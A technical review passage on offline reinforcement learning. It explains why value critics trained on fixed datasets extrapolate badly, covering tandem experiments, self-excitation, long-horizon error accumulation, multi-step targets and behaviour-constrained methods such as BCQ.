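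Kumar and colleagues trained SAC on HalfCheetah using only transitions recorded from an expert. The learned policy had negative returns, which is worse than a robot that stands still and scores about zero. Meanwhile, the critic's values grew so large that Kumar and colleagues plotted their logarithms.

Larger datasets from the same expert did not close the gap between the values and the returns. The gap looks like overfitting, where a network fits its training examples closely but does badly on new ones, and more data usually reduces overfitting. But more expert data mostly repeat the expert's actions, so they add little information about other actions.

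Kumar and colleagues ran TD3, with no protection against actions missing from the data, on a million transitions from a near-optimal policy and on a million from a uniformly random policy. TD3 failed on the near-optimal data but often did well on the random data, where the actor can hardly propose an unfamiliar action. But the two datasets also cover different states, and improving on a random policy is much easier than matching a near-optimal one.

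Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, made a closer comparison in DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional navigation tasks. One dataset came from a trained agent and the other from the same agent with 25% of its decisions replaced by random ones. The random decisions made the demonstrations worse, and behaviour cloning did considerably worse on the second dataset. But three of the five value-learning methods improved, and the other two stayed about the same. They attributed this to better coverage of the possible actions, though they tested only one navigation task in this way.

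The small grid from the previous section holds the data fixed and changes only the backup, so the backup must have carried the errors into the well-covered cells. However, the grid uses a table of values, so it can't show how a neural network extrapolates.

### Two learners with the same data

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, use the term "extrapolation error" for the error at unfamiliar actions and give three causes. The data may contain nothing similar to the action. The data may contain too few samples of a random outcome, so the recorded frequencies differ from the true probabilities. Or the action may be so rare in the data that it has little weight in the critic's training.

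They trained DDPG agents offline on three datasets for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot:

- The *final buffer* dataset holds everything that an online DDPG agent experienced in a million steps of training, with strong random noise added to its actions. It was meant to cover a wide range of states and actions.
- The *concurrent* dataset grows while an online agent trains, with less noise. The online and offline agents learn from the same stored transitions at the same time.
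- The *imitation* dataset holds a million transitions from a trained agent.

In all three cases, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that had collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. With the imitation data, it soon began taking actions that the expert never took, because the critic overestimated their value.

The concurrent case is the most informative because the two agents used the same algorithm and the same data. Yet the offline agent did far worse in every trial, while the online agent's value estimates stayed stable. Apart from their networks' starting values, the agents differed only in that the online agent's choices shaped the data. The online agent could therefore test the actions it overrated, while the offline agent could not.

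This gap would be easier to explain if the learners stored their values in a table. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that tabular Q-learning on a fixed dataset converges to the optimal values of a slightly different problem, in which an unrecorded action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its starting value in the table. Two learners with the same data could therefore reach different results only if their tables started with different values. A network has no separate entry for each action, so its values at unrecorded actions keep changing as it fits the recorded ones.

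*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) later compared methods on Atari video games, using data from a single policy. The standard methods did worse than the policy that produced the data, and the methods that scored best also had stable value estimates. This fits the extrapolation account, but a correlation across methods can't show that the stable estimates caused the better scores.

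### The tandem experiments

*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) developed the concurrent design into a series of tests. An active agent plays an Atari game and learns from its own experience. A passive agent with the same architecture but different starting weights trains on the same batches in the same order, and plays only when the researchers evaluate it. Both use Double DQN, a form of Q-learning for discrete actions in which one copy of the network picks the next action and another estimates its value.

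The passive agent usually did much worse than the active agent across 57 Atari games, in smaller control tasks, and with another type of agent. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of the states in the data, on average. Their value estimates were similar for the actions the active agent preferred, but less similar for other actions. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive agent strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimates kept growing.

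To test the role of bootstrapping, Ostrovski and colleagues used the active agent's networks to compute the passive agent's targets. Both agents then trained on the same data and targets, so the passive agent could no longer feed its own errors back into its training. It stopped overestimating values relative to the active agent. But the performance gap shrank only a little, and the passive agent still failed to learn well in all but the easiest games.

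A second design, the forked tandem, gives the passive agent an even better start. The researchers train an agent normally, freeze its policy and copy its network. The frozen policy keeps producing data, and only the copy continues to train. The copy begins as a good player and learns from data generated by its own initial policy. Its performance still collapsed in all but the easiest games. When it trained instead on the frozen agent's last million stored transitions, which came from many versions of the policy, the decline was slower but the outcome was much the same.

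Ostrovski and colleagues then removed bootstrapping. The passive network learned to predict the returns that had followed each recorded action, which is supervised learning with no maximum in the targets. It predicted them well, but the policy that chose its highest-valued actions collapsed as before. A network trained from new random weights also learned to predict the returns, but its policy never did better than random play.

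A critic can make accurate predictions on the data and still produce a bad policy, because the data contain few examples of the actions that the agent doesn't prefer. Suppose that an agent has four actions and picks one at random in 1% of its decisions. The three actions it doesn't prefer then make up only 0.75% of the data. If the critic is exactly right about the preferred action and 5 too high for the other three, its average error on the data is less than 0.04. But the policy will choose a wrong action wherever the preferred action is better than the next best by less than 5.

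Other variations changed the data or the network:

| Change | Effect on the passive agent |
|---|---|
| The active agent takes more random actions | Comes closer to the active agent |
| The game sometimes repeats the previous action | Little effect |
| The passive agent draws on 2 or 4 million stored transitions instead of 1 million | Falls behind more slowly |
| The passive agent makes more updates | Does worse |
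| Both agents use the Adam optimiser | Both improve, but the gap remains |
| Wider networks (small control tasks) | Smaller gap |
| Deeper networks (small control tasks) | Larger gap |
| 10–20% of the passive agent's data come from its own play | Much smaller gap |
| Half of its data come from its own play | No gap |

Randomness in the agent's choices helped but randomness in the game did not, presumably because only the first adds new actions to the data. The last two rows support the idea that an agent needs to try the actions it overrates. *MAD-TD* (2024) applies the same idea to online agents that make many updates per step. It uses a learned model of the environment to generate a small amount of extra data for the current policy's actions, so the values diverge less.

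Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping plays an "amplifying, rather than causal role". They attribute the error to a fixed data distribution combined with a network that extrapolates wrongly from it. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022), which also reports tandem experiments, suggests instead that Q-learning may not be efficient enough to exploit the active agent's data. But too little training can't be the whole reason, since additional updates made the passive agent worse.

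### What removing bootstrapping costs

Gulcehre and colleagues used a large collection of Atari data to test two alternatives to bootstrapping from the highest-valued next action. Behaviour value estimation still bootstraps, but from the value of the recorded next action, and the policy picks the highest-valued action only after training. The other method learns directly from the returns, without bootstrapping.

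On the full dataset, behaviour value estimation scored about as well as Double DQN, while learning from returns did poorly. The researchers then trained on smaller and smaller parts of the data and compared the critics' predictions with the returns the policies obtained in the game. Double DQN's overestimates became severe as the data shrank. Behaviour value estimation reduced them by orders of magnitude and scored considerably better on the small datasets.

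The forked tandem experiments included a similar method, with targets based on the frozen policy's own next actions, but the policy collapsed. One likely reason for the difference is that the full Atari collection is, as Gulcehre and colleagues note, large enough for networks to estimate values reasonably well, whereas the forked agent trained on little besides one policy's preferred actions. Leaving the maximum out of the targets doesn't help if the final policy can still choose actions whose values are badly estimated.

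*From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) also found that a model performed worse without bootstrapping. It compared two versions of the model, trained with the same architecture and offline data on a simple navigation task. The version with bootstrapped targets earned an average reward of 14.5 from random data and 18.3 from expert data, while the version that learned from returns earned 9.3 and 13.8. The reported uncertainty covers variation between episodes but not between training runs, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

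### The deadly triad

Researchers knew long before these experiments that value estimates can grow without limit. The deadly triad is the combination of three ingredients that makes this possible: function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, meaning data whose distribution differs from that of the policy under evaluation. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a very small example. State 1 always leads to state 2, and state 2 leads back to itself. There is only one action and all rewards are zero, so both true values are zero. The discount factor is 0.99. The critic has a single parameter $\theta$ and estimates the values as

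$$V(1) = \theta, \qquad V(2) = 2\theta$$

Suppose $\theta$ starts at 1. The target for state 1 is $0.99 \times 2 = 1.98$, while its estimate is 1, so training raises $\theta$. But this also raises the estimate for state 2 by twice as much, which raises the target too. At a learning rate of 0.1, each update at state 1 multiplies $\theta$ by 1.098, and after 100 updates $\theta$ is more than 11,000 times as large.

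Updates at state 2 pull the other way. There the target is 1.98 and the estimate is 2, so $\theta$ falls slightly. The average change in $\theta$ is proportional to

$$0.98\,p - 0.04\,(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of updates at state 1. The estimates diverge if $p$ is above about 4%. An agent that follows the process for a long time spends nearly all of it in state 2, so its own data would bring $\theta$ back to zero. A dataset with equal numbers of transitions from both states makes it explode.

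All three ingredients are necessary here. If each state had its own table entry, an update at state 1 would not change the value of state 2. If the targets were observed returns, they would all be zero. And if the data contained the states in the proportions that the process produces, the updates at state 2 would outweigh those at state 1.

In practice the triad often does less damage than this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports on a study of DQN, the simpler predecessor of Double DQN, in 57 Atari games. In most training runs the values surged and then recovered. According to the survey, such surges can damage the policy without showing in the training loss.

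Ostrovski and colleagues distinguish their result from the deadly triad because their passive agents failed even without bootstrapping. In their account, the agent fails when it plays because small errors in its values change its behaviour and lead it to states where the errors are larger.

### Self-excitation

The two-state critic diverges because an update raises its own target. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, show that the same thing can happen in neural networks, and call it self-excitation. Let $x = (s,a)$ be a recorded state and action, and let $x^* = (s',a')$ be the next state with the action that the policy prefers there. The loop runs as follows:

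1. The target $r + \gamma Q(x^*)$ is higher than the estimate $Q(x)$, so training raises $Q(x)$.
2. The same change to the network's weights also raises $Q(x^*)$.
3. If $\gamma$ times the rise at $x^*$ is larger than the rise at $x$, the estimate is now further below its target than before.
4. The next update is therefore larger, and the gap widens again.

How strongly an update at one input affects another depends on the network's gradients. The neural tangent kernel measures this:

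$$k(x,x') = \nabla_\theta Q(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta Q(x')$$

If a small update changes $Q(x)$ in proportion to $k(x,x)$, it changes $Q(x^*)$ in proportion to $k(x^*,x)$. With a single transition, the gap therefore grows when

$$\gamma\, k(x^*,x) - k(x,x) > 0$$

For the update at state 1 in the two-state example, the left-hand side is $0.99 \times 2 - 1 = 0.98$.

A real dataset has many transitions, and an update for one affects all the others. Let $u_t$ be the list of differences between estimates and targets after $t$ updates. Yue and colleagues show that for a very small learning rate $\eta$, and while the policy's preferred actions stay the same,

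$$u_{t+1} = (I + \eta A)\,u_t, \qquad A = \gamma\, G(X^*,X) - G(X,X)$$

Here $X$ lists the recorded state-action pairs, $X^*$ lists the next states with the preferred actions, and each matrix $G$ contains the kernel values for every pairing. If the largest eigenvalue of $A$ is positive, some pattern of errors grows with every update and the values diverge. Yue and colleagues call this eigenvalue the Self-Excite Eigenvalue Measure, or SEEM. In the two-state example with equal data from both states, it is 0.94.

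In tests on D4RL tasks with ordinary three-layer networks, raising the discount factor raised SEEM, and the runs with a positive SEEM were the ones whose values eventually passed a million. Within a single run, the values stayed stable until SEEM rose sharply.

The theory also predicts how fast the values grow. For a two-layer network trained with plain gradient descent, the inverse of the error size should fall linearly to zero, so the error becomes infinite at a definite step. Yue and colleagues fitted a line to steps 450–500 of one run and predicted a crash at step 605, which is when the run crashed. On that line, the error is only about 7 at step 500 and about 50 at step 590. With the more common Adam optimiser, the values should grow as the number of steps raised to the power of the number of layers, and with three layers they did grow roughly as the cube of the number of steps.

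These predictions hold only once the kernel has settled into a fixed pattern and the preferred actions have stopped changing. Yue and colleagues observed this in all their environments but can't explain why it happens. The preferred actions always moved to the edge of the allowed range, such as the largest torque a joint can apply. The analysis also leaves out the slowly moving target network that most practical methods use. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) warns more generally that kernel analysis normally rests on assumptions that don't fit common reinforcement learning training.

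A similar loop can occur with discrete actions. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes it in the Atari game *Alien*, where the network has a separate output for each of 18 actions. After a reward, training raises the value of the chosen action in one state. Similar states share most of the network, so that action's value rises in them too, while the other actions' values do not. That action then has the highest value in the next state, which raises the target.

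### Layer normalisation

Updating an ordinary network at a recorded action can change its output most at distant actions, because such networks behave like linear functions for very large inputs. A small change in slope near the data therefore becomes a large change in output far away. In a two-dimensional illustration by Yue and colleagues, an update at (0.1, 0.2) changed the output at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much as at the updated point.

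Layer normalisation rescales the signals inside a layer to a standard mean and spread for every input, so the output cannot keep growing with the size of the input. In the same illustration, the effect of an update was largest at the updated point and faded with distance.

Yue and colleagues compared several such changes on a Walker2D dataset, using TD3 without a slowly moving target network. Layer normalisation kept SEEM low and the values stable. Weight normalisation helped less, while weight decay and dropout, two common ways of preventing overfitting, made little difference. Batch normalisation worked at first, but SEEM later rose and the values oscillated. A cloning term in the policy's training also lowered SEEM, but it constrained the policy to stay close to the recorded behaviour.

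Layer normalisation helped most when data were scarce. With a random 1% of the transitions from nine movement datasets, the values diverged in all the methods tested, including those with a cloning term or a pessimistic critic. Layer normalisation raised the total score of conservative Q-learning, a pessimistic method, from about 50 to 300, and that of TD3 with a cloning term from 70 to 228. An expert would score 900, so both policies were still poor. With the full datasets, it changed the scores very little.

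*Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) independently tested layer normalisation on two datasets, with three runs each. Training was fastest and most stable with it in both the actor and the critic. On HalfCheetah, adding it only to the actor gave worse results than leaving it out.

Layer normalisation may not be enough in every case. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) proves that combining it with a penalty on large weights stabilises training, even when the data come from a different policy. In its experiments, only Baird's counterexample, a classic case of the deadly triad, needed the penalty. Yue and colleagues, however, report that their normalisation prevents divergence in that example.

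### Two kinds of failure

The tandem experiments and the self-excitation account mostly explain different failures, although they seem to disagree about bootstrapping. Exploding values, as in Kumar and colleagues' HalfCheetah runs, require bootstrapping, because observed returns are bounded and a network trained on them has fixed targets. A policy can choose the wrong action without bootstrapping, since a single set of wrong estimates is enough. In both cases the policy prefers actions that the data hardly cover, and the network extrapolates badly to them. Stable values are therefore a useful sign, but the policy may still be poor.

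Two recent papers limit how far the conclusion about bootstrapping extends. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) used a chain of states where the data covered every state and action evenly, and the critic's errors still built up over long horizons. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) found the same on a similar chain. Repeated backups can therefore cause serious errors even when no action is missing from the data. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) applies the tandem design to agents that learn a model of their environment, where the active agent can again use its own experience to correct its mistakes.

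None of these experiments trained a cost critic, but for costs the self-excitation loop drives estimates down instead of up. An update lowers the estimated cost of a recorded action, the estimate for the policy's preferred next action falls even further, and the target falls with it until it reaches the critic's floor, if there is one. The experiment with observed returns suggests that a cost critic could predict the recorded costs accurately and still lead the policy to an action whose cost it underestimates.

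## Long-horizon experiments where the true values are known

In most benchmarks nobody knows the true value of a state, so researchers judge a critic by how well its policy performs. A combination lock is an artificial problem in which they can calculate every value exactly. The data can also cover every state and action, so the critic's error can't come from actions missing from the data.

The lock has $H$ states in a row, with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the first state. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the end, and there is no discounting. In state $i$, counting from 0, the correct action is therefore worth $-(H-i)$ and the wrong one $-(H+1)$.

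With 4,096 states, the two actions in the last state have values of −1 and −4,097, so even an estimate with a large error ranks the correct action first. In the first state the values are −4,096 and −4,097, and an error of just over 1 in their difference reverses the ranking.

### How small residuals add up

Take a deterministic chain of states that a fixed policy follows to an end whose value is known. Let $Q_t$ be the critic's estimate at step $t$ and $Q^\pi_t$ the true value. The one-step residual is the gap between an estimate and the target computed from the next estimate:

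$$e_t = Q_t - r_t - Q_{t+1}$$

The true values satisfy $Q^\pi_t = r_t + Q^\pi_{t+1}$, so they have no residual. Subtracting this equation gives $e_t = \epsilon_t - \epsilon_{t+1}$, where $\epsilon_t = Q_t - Q^\pi_t$ is the error in the value. Adding up the residuals from step $t$ to the end cancels every error in between:

$$\epsilon_t = \sum_{\tau=t}^{H-1} e_\tau$$

*Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* derives this identity, which holds for any critic at any point in training. The training loss measures only the average squared residual, so a small loss doesn't guarantee a small error. Suppose a chain has 1,000 steps and every residual has size 0.1, which gives a loss of 0.01. If the residuals alternate in sign, the error at the start of the chain is zero. If their signs are random, it is typically about 3.2, and if they all have the same sign, it is 100.

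For residuals with mean zero and little correlation, the typical error at the start is $\sqrt{H L}$, where $L$ is the loss. Discounting limits how much this error grows with $H$. At $\gamma = 0.995$, random residuals stop adding up after about 100 steps.

### One-step learning on the lock

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* compares two versions of DQN on locks with 256 to 4,096 states. One uses one-step targets, and the other adds up 64 recorded rewards before using an estimate. On the longest lock, the second version needs 64 backups instead of 4,096 to carry a value from the end to the start. The researchers trained each version on two datasets, one with even coverage of single transitions and one with even coverage of 64-step segments, and kept the better result.

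The two versions fitted their targets about equally well. But the one-step version had much larger errors relative to the true values, and its performance fell faster as the lock grew. Within a lock, the errors increased with distance from the end. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target networks helped little or not at all.

*Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* measures the same effect on locks with 512 to 4,096 states, after a million updates. On clean data, the one-step critic's average error grew by three orders of magnitude from the shortest lock to the longest. The square-root law predicts that a lock eight times as long should have an error only 2.8 times as large.

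The paper's appendix explains when the law fails. If the residuals have a fixed size and the same sign, the error grows in proportion to the length, which here would mean an eightfold increase. The residuals may share a sign because training shrinks the estimates towards zero. If the shrinkage is a small fraction $\kappa$, each residual is $-\kappa Q_t$, which is positive because all the values are negative. The residuals are then also larger where the values are larger in magnitude, and the error at the start is about $\kappa H^2/2$. It would therefore increase 64-fold, still far less than the measured increase.

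The remaining gap suggests that the residuals were much larger on the long lock, probably because training was incomplete. The appendix lists limited training and the lag of the target network among the reasons residuals persist. In one of the paper's two sets of robot experiments, the target network moves 0.5% of the way towards the main network at each update, so it trails by about 200 updates. If the lock experiment used the same setting, a value would need roughly 100,000 updates to travel back through 512 states and 820,000 to travel through 4,096. Training would then have left plenty of time for values to settle on the short lock but very little on the long one. This explanation is an inference from the settings.

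A table of values trained to convergence on the lock has no residuals to accumulate, so a long horizon doesn't make the error inevitable.

### Longer backups and their bias

An $n$-step target uses more recorded rewards and fewer estimates:

$$Y_t^{(n)} = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_{t+n-1} + V(s_{t+n})$$

The drawback is that the target follows the recorded actions for $n-1$ steps after the first action, although the learned policy might act differently. The advantage $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$ measures how much better an action is than the policy's own behaviour. A recorded action that is worse has a negative advantage and lowers the target by the size of that advantage.

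*Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* combines both effects in an approximate law for the squared error at the start:

$$\text{error}^2 \approx \frac{H}{n}\,L^{(n)} + \left(1-\frac1n\right)^2 H^2 \bar{A}^2$$

Here $L^{(n)}$ is the training loss with $n$-step targets and $\bar{A}$ is the average advantage of the recorded actions that the targets include. A larger $n$ reduces the first term because fewer residuals add up, but increases the second because the targets include more recorded actions. Random residuals partly cancel, but if the learned policy is nearly optimal, almost every recorded action is no better than the policy's own choice, so the shortfalls add up.

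The table shows the typical error for a chain of 1,000 steps, assuming a loss of 1 for every $n$.

| Average advantage $\bar{A}$ | $n=1$ | $n=10$ | $n=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 10 | 3 |
| −0.01 | 32 | 13 | 10 |
| −0.1 | 32 | 91 | 99 |

Long backups are clearly better when the recorded actions are nearly optimal and clearly worse when they aren't. A dataset often contains both kinds of action, sometimes within one trajectory, so no single $n$ suits all of it.

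The method that gives the paper its name, HQL for short, therefore decides at each recorded action whether the target should continue through it:

$$Y_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) + \gamma\, c_{t+1}\left(Y_{t+1} - Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\right)$$

HQL sets the gate $c_{t+1}$ by sampling $N$ actions from a cloned policy and comparing their values with that of the recorded action. If the recorded action's value is at least as high as the highest of theirs, the gate is 1 and the target includes the next part of the trajectory. Otherwise the gate is 0 and the target ends in an ordinary one-step estimate. The gate relies on the critic's ranking, so a wrong ranking can let a bad action into the target or keep a good one out.

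The researchers tested this on locks with deliberately corrupted data. For every state and action, they recorded 100 segments of up to 64 steps that began with that action and then followed the correct ones. They replaced each later action with the wrong one with a small probability, chosen so that they expected between 12% and 75% of the segments to contain at least one mistake. On the lock, a single mistake in state 3,000 adds 3,001 steps.

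The 64-step critic did well on clean data but diverged with any corruption. Corruption didn't affect the one-step critic, which still had large errors on long locks. HQL stayed accurate on clean data, and on corrupted data it had smaller errors than either critic at every lock length.

### A thousand times more data

The lock shows that long chains can cause large errors, but more data might be enough to prevent them in a real task. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* tests this on OGBench, a set of simulated robot tasks for offline learning. In the hardest tasks, a robot arm rearranges eight cubes or solves a "Lights Out" puzzle with 20 or 24 buttons, and a humanoid robot walks through a giant maze. The researchers generated up to a billion transitions for each task, 1,000 times as many as in a usual dataset.

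They compared behaviour cloning with three methods that learn values, including SAC with a cloning term. No method solved all four tasks, and every method failed completely with eight cubes. Success rates often levelled off far below 100% as the data grew.

The researchers removed other obstacles by giving the agents exact positions instead of camera images and leaving out goals that might require generalising beyond the data. The same methods generally did well with two cubes or 16 buttons, using data from the same scripts, so the scripts produce useful behaviour. But extra cubes make a task more complex as well as longer, so this comparison alone doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon.

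They then tried nine changes to SAC with a cloning term, including networks with up to 591 million parameters, Transformers, ten critics instead of two, and five times as much training. Several helped in the maze, but none worked as well across the tasks as shortening the horizon.

The clearest evidence is that replacing one-step targets with $n$-step targets, while keeping the networks and training objectives the same, substantially improved the results on many tasks. Together with the lock experiment, this supports the view that accumulated value error is a major cause.

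Bootstrapping error isn't the only obstacle on long tasks. Behaviour cloning has no critic, yet it also improved on some tasks when the researchers split the policy into two levels, one that proposes a subgoal and one that chooses actions to reach it. The mapping from a distant goal to the right action can be too complex for a single policy to learn. SHARSA, the researchers' own method, shortens both the critic's horizon and the policy's by letting a critic choose among subgoals from a cloned policy. It was the only approach to make real progress on all four tasks, though it didn't master them all.

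### Practice after offline training

Many results for these remedies come from agents that first train offline and then practise in the environment. In *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, HQL averages 74% success after practice on six groups of OGBench tasks, compared with 49% for the best ordinary multi-step method. Before practice, HQL averages 40%. In a giant maze with a four-legged robot, practice raises its success rate from 1% to 87%. Only the scores before practice apply to an agent that must rely on a fixed dataset.

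With the gate, about 77% of HQL's targets cover one step, 17% cover two, and none covers more than six of the 16 available. Without it, the same 16-step windows gave the worst average result of the methods in that comparison. Most of the benefit therefore comes from avoiding bad recorded actions.

### Inequalities between distant values

Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026), in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, keep the one-step targets and add a check over longer distances. The best possible value of an action can't be lower than the expected result of following the recorded actions for a while and acting optimally afterwards:

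$$Q^*(s_i,a_i) \ge \mathbb{E}\left[G_{i:j} + \gamma^{j-i} \max_a Q^*(s_j,a)\right]$$

where $G_{i:j}$ is the discounted reward recorded between steps $i$ and $j$. Suppose five recorded steps earn −5 in total and lead to a state worth −10. Leaving discounting aside, the first action is then worth at least −15. If the critic's estimate is −30, a penalty pushes it up, but if it is −12 there is no penalty. A second inequality limits later values. If the best value at the start is −20 and the five steps earn −5, no action at the end can be worth more than −15.

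In the giant humanoid maze, the longest task in OGBench, LQL reached 75.7% after practice. One-step learning scored 0%, and multi-step learning scored 38.4% with four steps but 6.1% with 64. All rewards are −1 or 0, so no true value can be positive, but the average estimate rose above zero in 14 of 15 one-step runs and its magnitude grew to more than 900. Self-excitation can produce this kind of runaway growth. LQL's estimates stayed within the valid range.

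The inequalities hold on average, but LQL applies them to single trajectories, so a lucky outcome can push a correct estimate too high. Abraham and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the actions, and LQL still did at least as well as one-step learning.

### Choosing several actions at once

Action chunking treats a short sequence of actions as one decision. A critic that evaluates eight actions at a time needs an eighth as many backups. Its target doesn't have the bias of ordinary multi-step learning, because the critic evaluates the same recorded actions that the target uses.

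But the agent can't react to new observations within a chunk, and it has many more options to search. A chunk of eight actions is a list of 40 numbers for a robot arm with five controls, and 168 for the humanoid robot. In *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, the standard chunking method solved the two-cube and household-style scene tasks almost perfectly after practice, slightly better than HQL, but scored 0% in both humanoid mazes. Adding the gate to chunks raised the average from 45% to 81%.

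The paper also tests this combination on OCBench, which Park and Levine (2026) introduced in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*. The benchmark has 28 tasks in which a robot arm makes 50 decisions per second, and its scripted demonstrations imitate features of human ones, such as smooth movements and occasional mistakes. Nearly all the tasks give a reward only on success. In the tests, episodes could last from 1,000 to 5,000 steps.

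Across eight tasks, the gated method reached 82% after practice, compared with 53% for 100-step targets and 46% for 200-step targets. The 200-step targets did worse than the 100-step targets on seven tasks, as expected from the bias term. One of the largest gaps, 91% against 15%, was on a button puzzle from a group whose demonstrations Park and Levine describe as highly suboptimal. These figures come from a single training run per task, so small differences mean little.

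### Predicting several steps ahead

A learned model of the environment can replace recorded trajectories with predictions of what the current policy would do. This removes the bias caused by recorded actions but introduces prediction errors, which grow when each prediction builds on the last.

*Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) trains a model that takes ten actions and predicts the state after all of them. A prediction 100 steps ahead then needs ten calls instead of 100. On recorded trajectories from the button puzzle, the errors of a single-step model grew out of control within 100 steps, and longer chunks greatly reduced them. Performance fell again when the chunks were too long. The paper's method, MAC, chooses among chunks sampled from a cloned policy and doesn't penalise uncertain predictions.

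Trained purely offline on 100 million transitions, MAC solved 30% of the eight-cube tests, while SHARSA solved 19% and $n$-step SAC with a cloning term solved none. MAC scored 99% on the 20-button puzzle but 0% in the giant humanoid maze. Park and colleagues attribute this failure to the difficulty of predicting a walking robot's contacts with the ground.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (Chung, Lee and Oh, 2026) trains a model to directly predict a state that the policy might reach after a given number of steps $n$. The value target combines the current reward with the weighted reward and value at that predicted state. To learn long predictions, the model trains on its own shorter ones, so some of the bootstrapping moves from the critic into the model. The method starts with short horizons and caps the longest ones to keep training stable.

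They compared this model, UHM, with a method that averages targets of different lengths along the recorded trajectories. All training was offline.

| OGBench tasks | Recorded trajectories | UHM |
|---|---|---|
| 50 standard tasks | 52% | 55% |
| 25 tasks with noisy data | 23% | 39% |
| 25 long tasks | 13% | 22% |

UHM's clear lead on noisy data fits the idea that poor recorded actions bias multi-step targets. But in the giant humanoid maze, the recorded trajectories gave 46%, while UHM gave only 10%.

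The maze shows how much the results depend on the method and the data:

| Method in the giant humanoid maze | Transitions | Offline only | After practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n$-step SAC with a cloning term | 100 million | 82% | – |
| SHARSA | 100 million | 43% | – |
| MAC | 100 million | 0% | – |
| Recorded trajectories, several lengths | 10 million | 46% | – |
| UHM | 10 million | 10% | – |
| LQL | 100 million | – | 76% |
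| HQL | 4 million | 10% | 28% |
| Chunks of eight actions | 4 million | 0% | 0% |

The rows come from four studies with different test goals and policies, so only rows from the same study are directly comparable. Still, a simple multi-step method did best in both purely offline studies that used larger datasets, while both learned models did badly.

### Rare and delayed costs

None of these experiments trained a cost critic, so what follows about costs is an inference. Suppose a trajectory of 1,000 steps ends in a predictable collision with a cost of 1, and every other step has a cost of 0. Without discounting, the true future cost is 1 at every step. A critic that outputs 0 everywhere has a residual of −1 at the collision and 0 elsewhere, which gives a loss of 0.001. If only one trajectory in 100 contains a collision, the critic's training loss over the dataset is just 0.00001, even though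 it misses every collision.

Two likely causes of persistent residuals lower cost estimates. If training shrinks estimates by a factor of 1.001 at each backup, the estimate 1,000 steps before the collision is only $1.001^{-1000} = 0.37$. If the network's outputs start near zero and training ends too early, the cost may never reach the early states.

A lower discount factor reduces the number of steps over which errors can add up, but it also shrinks the distant costs that the critic is supposed to predict. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision 1,000 steps ahead adds only 0.00004 to the cost value. At $\gamma = 0.9999$ it adds 0.90, but errors can then add up over thousands of steps.

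Multi-step targets propagate costs backward faster, but they can overestimate or underestimate them. A policy that weighs reward against cost doesn't minimise cost, so the recorded actions may be safer than its own. If careful drivers produced the data and the learned policy takes more risks, a multi-step target underestimates the policy's cost. HQL's gate could reduce this bias if it compared actions by $Q_r - \lambda Q_c$, which the policy maximises, and used the result for both critics.

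LQL's inequalities don't apply to such a cost critic on its own, because they assume a policy that optimises the estimated quantity. Even for a policy that only minimises cost, rare events can make the estimate too low. Suppose the best available manoeuvre leads to a collision with a cost of 10 in one case out of ten, so its true cost is 1. In the nine safe recordings, any estimate above 0 is penalised, but in the tenth, which contains the collision, an estimate below 10 is not. If the ordinary loss and this penalty have equal weight, and the second inequality is ignored, the best-fitting estimate is about 0.53, roughly half the true cost.

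## Benchmark evidence on keeping the policy near the data

In an actor-critic method, unrecorded actions can do harm both during training, when the policy proposes next actions for the critic's targets, and afterwards, when the trained policy acts on the critic's values. A behaviour anchor keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. Methods differ in where they apply the anchor and how they define closeness.

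Most of the evidence from before 2025 comes from D4RL's movement tasks. The robot earns reward at every step in these tasks, so long chains of backups matter less than in the OGBench tasks in the previous section.

### Choosing among sampled actions

Fujimoto and colleagues introduced BCQ (batch-constrained deep Q-learning) alongside their Hopper experiments. It first trains a generative model, a network that turns random noise into actions like those recorded in a given state. It then chooses an action as follows:

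1. Draw $n$ candidate actions from the model.
2. Let a second network shift each candidate by at most $\Phi$ to raise the critic's value.
3. Take the candidate with the highest value.

BCQ uses this procedure to choose both the next action in the critic's targets and the action the agent takes. It is behaviour cloning when $n=1$ and $\Phi=0$, and approaches ordinary Q-learning when $n$ and $\Phi$ are very large.

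Fujimoto and colleagues prove that when values are stored in a table and actions have deterministic outcomes, a backup restricted to recorded actions finds the best policy that stays within the data. From any recorded state, this policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy. The proof assumes that the data don't break off in the middle of an episode. The guarantee fails when outcomes are random, because a single lucky transition can make an action look better than it is.

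In tests, BCQ matched or beat the behaviour policy on every dataset, and the only method that did better than BCQ was behavioural cloning on expert data. One dataset held 100,000 transitions from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and with added noise otherwise. BCQ did much better than this demonstrator. The expert's own choices were still the most common actions in the data, so the actions sampled from BCQ's generative model probably included good ones.

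### Matching the support or the probabilities

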